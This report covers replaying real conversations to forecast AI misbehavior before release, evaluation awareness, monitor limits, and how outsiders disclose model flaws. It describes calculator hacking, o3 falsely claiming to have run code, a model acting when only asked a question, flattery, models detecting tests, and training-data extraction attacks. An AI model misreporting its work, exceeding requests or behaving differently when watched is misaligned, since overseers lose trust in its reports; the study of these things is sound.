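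After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in its comparison figures. Correcting each one made its method look worse. The simulation still gave better estimates than the difficult prompts for 6 of the 9 kinds of prohibited content, but the researchers warn against treating this as confirmed because they corrected the figures so late.

### Why the replay missed calculator hacking

A forecast can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulated product differs from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If R_old is the rate in replays of GPT-5.2's conversations, R_new the rate in replays of GPT-5.4's conversations, and P the rate in real use, then

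R_old / P = (R_old / R_new) × (R_new / P)

The first factor on the right reflects the change in conversations, and the second reflects the artificial conditions of the replay. The two can cancel out. If old conversations double the estimate and the artificial conditions halve it, the forecast is correct despite both errors.

The artificial conditions caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. If those conditions had matched the real product perfectly, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated answers differently from ChatGPT. They have since fixed the software, but have not yet shown that a new forecast of calculator hacking would be accurate.

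Conversations in which the model uses tools are still harder to replay. A coding model may use tools hundreds of times in one task, editing files and contacting other computers, and the developer cannot easily restore everything to its earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which its own staff had used Codex. The imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to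 the 50% expected from guessing. The judge and the imitator both ran on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might still be able to tell the continuations apart.

OpenAI used such replays to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 before release. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several ways. For example, it more often treated existing work as its own or took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of these faults were minor. By September 2026, OpenAI had run a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

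### Evaluation awareness

Replays may also help with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave with users.

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with replays of such conversations and with several conventional test sets, including competition mathematics, coding tasks and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme against its developer. A separate instance of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and decided whether it came from real use or a test. It labeled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test set.

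The 5.4% is a false-alarm rate. Many of those conversations came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The conventional tests were recognizable from their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py".

This experiment measured whether the model could recognize a test when asked, so the researchers also searched its chain of thought for signs of unprompted thinking about tests. The model explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% of the transcripts from two groups of alignment tests. It reasoned about oversight in general, which the researchers call metagaming, in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% and 76% of the transcripts from those two groups. On all three measures, the rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

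In this experiment, GPT-5.2 was continuing from its own earlier replies. Before a launch, the new model must continue from its predecessor's replies, and their unfamiliar style could reveal that the conversation is artificial. The results for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring, since it mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replays of GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 of every 100,000 real answers.

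Evaluation awareness remains a problem in the rest of OpenAI's testing, despite the replays. OpenAI still lists it as a limitation of its alignment evaluations in the GPT-6 Astra system card.

### What a replay can miss

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so the company still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests for rarer dangers.

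Finding a new kind of misbehavior takes more examples than measuring a known one. When the team checked real conversations with GPT-5.4, it assumed that the audit would detect any new behavior that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. It calculated that the audit could reliably find only behaviors that occurred in at least one in 35,000 conversations. If each of ChatGPT's 800 million users received one answer a week, a behavior at that threshold would still appear about 23,000 times a week.

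Even ten examples help only if the audit flags them as a problem. OpenAI tested this with the monitor it uses for coding sessions, which rates misbehavior from 0 to 4. When the company removed a known type of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 examples at least 2. But it rated fewer than half of them 3, and OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. A new and serious fault could therefore be rated too low for anyone to review it.

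The evidence that replays can find new faults comes from a single case. OpenAI's June 2026 post says in one place that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release" and in another that it "would have surfaced" it. The second wording is correct, because the researchers already knew about the behavior when they ran the simulation. Calculator hacking was also fairly common in GPT-5.1, which made it easier to find. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior, so that launch provided no test of whether a replay would have caught one.

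An accurate forecast also does not prove that the graders are right. The same graders, based on GPT-5 Thinking, score both the replays and the real conversations. If they miss half the cases of fabricated facts in each, the forecast can match the outcome even though both figures are half the true rate. For some behaviors, the graders also depend on a chain of thought that accurately reflects what the model is doing, and future models' reasoning may be less transparent.

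The ChatGPT study covered only reasoning models and only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex and conversations with attached files. People who choose a temporary chat for an embarrassing or painful subject may receive different answers from those in the sample.

The method also uses past conversations to predict future ones, even though the news and the school year change what people ask about. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many behaviors varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. They now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

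Each replay stops after one new answer. The researchers report that in early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. That finding may hold for fabricated facts, which can appear in any answer, but it is less convincing for harm that builds up over a long conversation.

OpenAI designed the method, ran it on its own data and graded the results with its own model. It registered its forecasts publicly and reported unfavorable results, which many developers do not do. But outsiders cannot repeat the study, because the conversations are private.

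### Which earlier faults a replay might have caught

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 seems the best candidate for replay, because its flattery was common, appeared in single answers and did not depend on tools. OpenAI could have replayed a few thousand ordinary conversations with the old and new versions and compared how often each flattered the user, but someone would have had to ask for that comparison. The 2026 study does not include sycophancy among its 20 behaviors, although OpenAI has had a way to grade it since August 2025.

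One advantage of using replays to test for delusional conversations like those of 2025 is that they keep the earlier messages, as the New York Times did when it tried Allan Brooks's conversation on other chatbots. But developers need such conversations to replay, and there were probably few before the spring of 2025. A replay that generates only one answer also can't show whether a new model would lead a healthy user into a delusion over several weeks. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are not reassuring either, because encouragement of emotional reliance was three times as common as predicted.

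Goblin metaphors became more common in the models that the study covers, yet OpenAI names calculator hacking as the only new misalignment it found in their ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI was auditing for misconduct, which doesn't include goblin metaphors. Counting words in the replays would have been more useful for detecting the metaphors. Both models answer the same messages, so a rise in "goblin" could not come from more users asking about fantasy games.

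xAI could have replayed recent threads on X before it updated Grok in July 2025, as it did afterwards to check its repair. The replay would have worked only if it had passed through the code that added the old instructions. To catch Grok 4's interest in Elon Musk's opinions, the graders would also have had to read its searches and not just its answers.

Microsoft had conversations from its trial of the Sydney chatbot in India, including Deepa Gupta's quarrel with it. Replaying them with the final version of Bing Chat might have produced similar insults, though not the ones that later press coverage provoked. Glitch tokens appeared far too rarely in ordinary conversations for replays to reveal them.

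### Replays with public conversations

Outside researchers can also replay conversations if they have a public collection, such as WildChat. It contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the chats. OpenAI replayed 100,000 of these conversations with its newer models and compared the results with real use.

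Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent ChatGPT conversations but still informative. Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a new model is slightly worse than the previous one.

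GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the WildChat replays, about as often as in real use. The old conversations could not have contained the behavior, so the new model must have introduced it. An outside group with access to GPT-5.1 might therefore have found it without OpenAI's private data.

Despite this success, forecasts were generally worse for behaviors that involve tools or longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six behaviors in this group, including calculator hacking and lying about tools, and the group's forecasting errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviors. WildChat's conversations are also short. About two thirds of those in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Such conversations are unlikely to show what happens after hundreds of messages about a new theory of mathematics.

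Outsiders usually have to grade answers without the raw chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from their grader, the average error for misaligned behaviors rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

Researchers can also use a public collection of conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge which answers were misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

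The researchers acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI might favor OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with another judge, o3, and got nearly the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The agreement with Petri is better evidence against a strong bias, though it could also mean that both methods measure general quality more than the serious misconduct Petri was built to find.

### Searching for unhappy users

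OpenAI has also tried to find unknown faults after release by looking at how people react. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. The models then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it and grouped similar problems, without needing to be told which faults to expect.

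In one conversation, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its center was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, named a different earthquake and repeated the mistake when the user objected. Another user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT's macro deleted entire rows, and the user reported that all the data was gone. The fault became obvious only from that reaction, so a grader who saw only the request and the code might have accepted the answer.

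The search also found patterns that are harmless in a single answer. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, eight turns in a row, when it could have just taken the next step. The user eventually told it to stop.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Mood can therefore help reviewers choose which conversations to read, but a worsening mood is weak evidence of a violation. For example, if 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of those with a worsening mood would, and a reviewer who read 100 of them would find no violation in about 98.

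Finding faults therefore depends mostly on the judging model. On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 identified faults better than o3, which did better than o1. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this kind of review.

The method is least likely to find faults that please people, such as GPT-4o's flattery, or that give them no reason to be upset, such as calculator hacking. Sheahan reports that the judges found some faults that users had apparently not noticed, but they found them in conversations where the mood had worsened for some reason. To find faults that don't upset users, OpenAI also needs monitors that check conversations regardless of mood, like those that rated GPT-5.1's deception.

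Failures in staff use now supply tests as well, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes.

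## How outsiders report model flaws to developers

A developer can search its own records for faults, but outsiders often know things those records don't contain, such as what a user did after the conversation ended. How outsiders report their findings largely determines whether the developer learns of them and can use them.

### What each route carries and loses

Rating buttons are the easiest way for users to report a flaw. A thumbs-down is attached to a specific answer, so the developer can look up what the user wrote. But it doesn't explain what was wrong, and people also give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, as OpenAI learned from GPT-4o.

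An email or a post on a support forum lets the user explain the problem, but somebody at the company has to read it and know whom to tell. The complaint from India about Sydney got no further than a confused representative. The March 2025 emails about ChatGPT's revelations had more effect, probably because the senders wrote directly to Sam Altman and other leaders.

Social media is much faster, and other users can try the same prompt within minutes. But screenshots are unreliable, and attackers can see a public post as soon as the developer can. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people post jailbreaks on social media partly because even experienced researchers struggle to find official channels.

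Journalists can check a user's account and press the company for an answer. Few support desks would examine a complaint as thoroughly as the New York Times examined Allan Brooks's. But newspapers prefer striking cases, and their articles rarely contain everything an engineer needs to reproduce a fault.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reports that meet published rules. They attract skilled testers but miss flaws that the rules exclude. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it to the company privately and publishes only after giving the company time to fix it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes a 30-year history of such practices in computer security. The company gets the technical details and a deadline, but an ordinary user is unlikely to know the procedure exists.

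Incident databases collect cases from many companies, which makes recurring faults easier to see. The best known is the AI Incident Database. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) uses 1,130 incidents from it, up to the end of 2024. These databases are useful for research, but an entry doesn't oblige any developer to respond.

### ChatGPT's memorized training text

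On 11 July 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities discovered that they could make ChatGPT write out passages from its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August, allowed 90 days for a fix, and published the result in November in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023). With $200 worth of queries to gpt-3.5-turbo, they extracted more than 10,000 memorized examples, and they estimated that further queries could yield over ten times as many. Since training data can contain private information, such a leak can affect people who have never used ChatGPT.

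Earlier methods had made the model look about 50 times more private than any previous model, but the new attack made it emit training data 150 times as often as it did in normal use. Post-training had mostly hidden the memorized text without removing it.

This was a deliberate attack, so it is not a user discovery in the same sense as Bing's insults. But several independent researchers also found the underlying flaw in early August, before OpenAI had received the report, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. They did not realize that the strange output was training data, and neither had Nasr and colleagues at first. To prove that it was, the team had to combine public datasets into a nine-terabyte collection and search it for exact matches.

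OpenAI received notice of the flaw seven weeks after its discovery. Checking a result takes time, but the company could not work on a fix in the meantime, and some details were already public. When others could find a flaw by accident, an early warning with incomplete evidence may be more useful than a finished report.

### Four companies and a second deadline

A. Feder Cooper, a member of the 2023 team, later helped test whether released models would reproduce whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed, so we can't use them to rank the companies. Most attempts with other books recovered 10% or less.

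The researchers notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and again set a 90-day deadline. They list acknowledgments from all but xAI. On 29 November they noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat app, but they do not attribute this to their report. When the deadline passed on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some systems.

The customary 90-day disclosure deadline comes from software, where engineers can often correct the faulty code. Memorized text is spread across a model's parameters, so a developer may have to filter the output, retrain the model or retire it. A deadline still prevents a company from delaying publication forever, but there may be no fix by then.

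### A standard report for several recipients

An earlier paper led by Shayne Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith research, and shared disclosure among developers whose models have the same flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes similar recommendations and gives an example of sharing in which a coordination center labels incoming reports. Meta could subscribe to reports labeled "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could follow those about cybersecurity.

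A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to punish testers who follow agreed rules. Without it, a researcher whose tests break the company's terms of use may lose access to the model or face a lawsuit. The promise covers only the company's own actions, so it doesn't protect testers from criminal prosecution. For example, if a model produces sexual images of children, even keeping them as evidence may be a crime.

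Longpre and colleagues have since built a reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, after surveying 12 existing ones and consulting 49 experts. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most recorded little about the model beyond its name. Developers said they also needed the version, the user's location and how the user had reached the model, since someone may use Claude through Anthropic's website, the API or another company's product. The researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

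A user reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine the remaining questions, and only a few of those are compulsory. If the report involves abuse material, the system does not accept it and directs the user to the proper authorities. Otherwise the user can download a standard file or send it to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

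The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI exchange information about flaws and threats. But the Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the agreement is limited to risks to national security and public safety, so a report about flattery would not qualify. The institute also notes that it is unclear how the companies use the agreement.

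### Objections to wider reporting

Easier reporting may overwhelm developers with weak reports, and FLARE-AI could make this worse by sending one poor report to dozens of companies. Its designers hope that better questions will make reports quicker to sort. Companies can also require proof, as OpenAI does when it accepts reports of certain prompt injections only if the attack works at least half the time. This saves its staff from investigating chance results, but a similar rule for ordinary behavior would exclude most rare faults. Calculator hacking, for instance, appeared in far fewer than 1% of GPT-5.4's answers.

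Another objection is that publishing flaws helps attackers. Coordinated disclosure reduces this risk by delaying publication, and FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports that someone could steal. But Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports in one place could attract attackers. Secrecy is also risky, as the 2023 case shows, because other people may already have found the same weakness.

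The lack of an agreed definition of a flaw is harder to resolve. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* defines a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design". Under this definition, xAI could argue that an offensive answer from Grok was not a flaw because Grok had been instructed to be blunt. Longpre and colleagues' definition includes anything that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It would cover the Grok answer if chatbots are subject to an implicit policy against abusing people, but xAI might not accept that they are.

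FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw and sorts them afterwards. This is sensible because people reporting flaws should not have to settle a dispute between experts first. Each developer still decides which flaws to fix.

### What companies accept in late 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accept reports about model behavior as well as conventional security faults, but within narrow limits. The table shows how Longpre and colleagues classified six of the forms they surveyed.

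| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability program | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No |
| OpenAI's content report | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents | 7 | Yes |

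Google's vulnerability program covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack the company defines, and it sends reports about offensive or illegal content elsewhere. The survey did not include reporting forms from Meta or xAI, though the companies may have them.

OpenAI has since widened its rules. Its Safety Bug Bounty, announced on 25 March, accepts reports of safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities, such as an agent taking a harmful action (OpenAI, 2026). The program excludes jailbreaks that merely make a model rude. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. Someone reporting the sycophancy of April 2025 might have struggled to name such a remedy. Jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons go to a private program, whose top reward OpenAI (2026) doubled to $50,000 in July.

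*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that all three companies' programs are too narrow. Wider industry data supports this. Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% addressed AI security in their policies. Conventional security faults were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucination. Yet most of the public incidents they examined concerned the content of a model's answers, which the formal channels cover less often.

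### When a complaint creates a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to track and report serious incidents. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

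The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commits its signatories to make it easier for users to report serious incidents and to look for them in the press, on social media and in incident databases. The deadline for the first report to the authorities depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
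- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough, and the root cause analysis can come later.

An ordinary complaint can therefore trigger a reporting deadline, but only if it reveals serious harm. Suppose a woman in France writes that her brother was hospitalized with psychosis after weeks of talking to a chatbot. Serious harm to mental health qualifies, so a signatory has 15 days to report the case if it finds the connection to the chatbot reasonably likely. A company that blames the illness on something else may decide it has nothing to report. If she had complained only that the chatbot praised her brother's bad ideas, no deadline would apply.

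California sets a much higher threshold. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The incidents include

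- unauthorized access to a model's internal numbers, or loss of control of a model, that results in death or injury,
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single event, and
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

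The brother's hospitalization would not meet this definition, and neither would Bing's insults, GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's praise of Hitler.

Members of the public can report critical incidents through the same portal as companies, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Under the law, Cal OES "shall review" developers' reports but "may review" those from the public. Developers must publish a way for people to contact them, but the incident rules do not require a reply.

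Other users will learn little from the incident reports sent to California. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain them through records requests, though the state will start publishing a report about the incidents in 2027. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists what happens after a report is filed as one of seven basic choices in designing a reporting system. California has left much of this undecided, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the consequences of a report as unclear.

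### Access before release

Some outsiders test models before release. In 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and found that it often claimed to have done things it had not, such as running code on a computer, and defended these claims when challenged. Transluce was checking the model's claims about its own actions, but a user who received a plausible answer would have had little reason to suspect they were false.

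Early access lets the developer act before anyone is harmed, and testers can report to people who expect to hear from them. But the developer chooses the testers and decides how long they have. OpenAI's promised alpha phase would also admit volunteers, though the company would still set the conditions of their access.

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but it does not guarantee outsiders access to their models. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation if they report a problem to the authorities. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer may therefore not be invited to test its next model.
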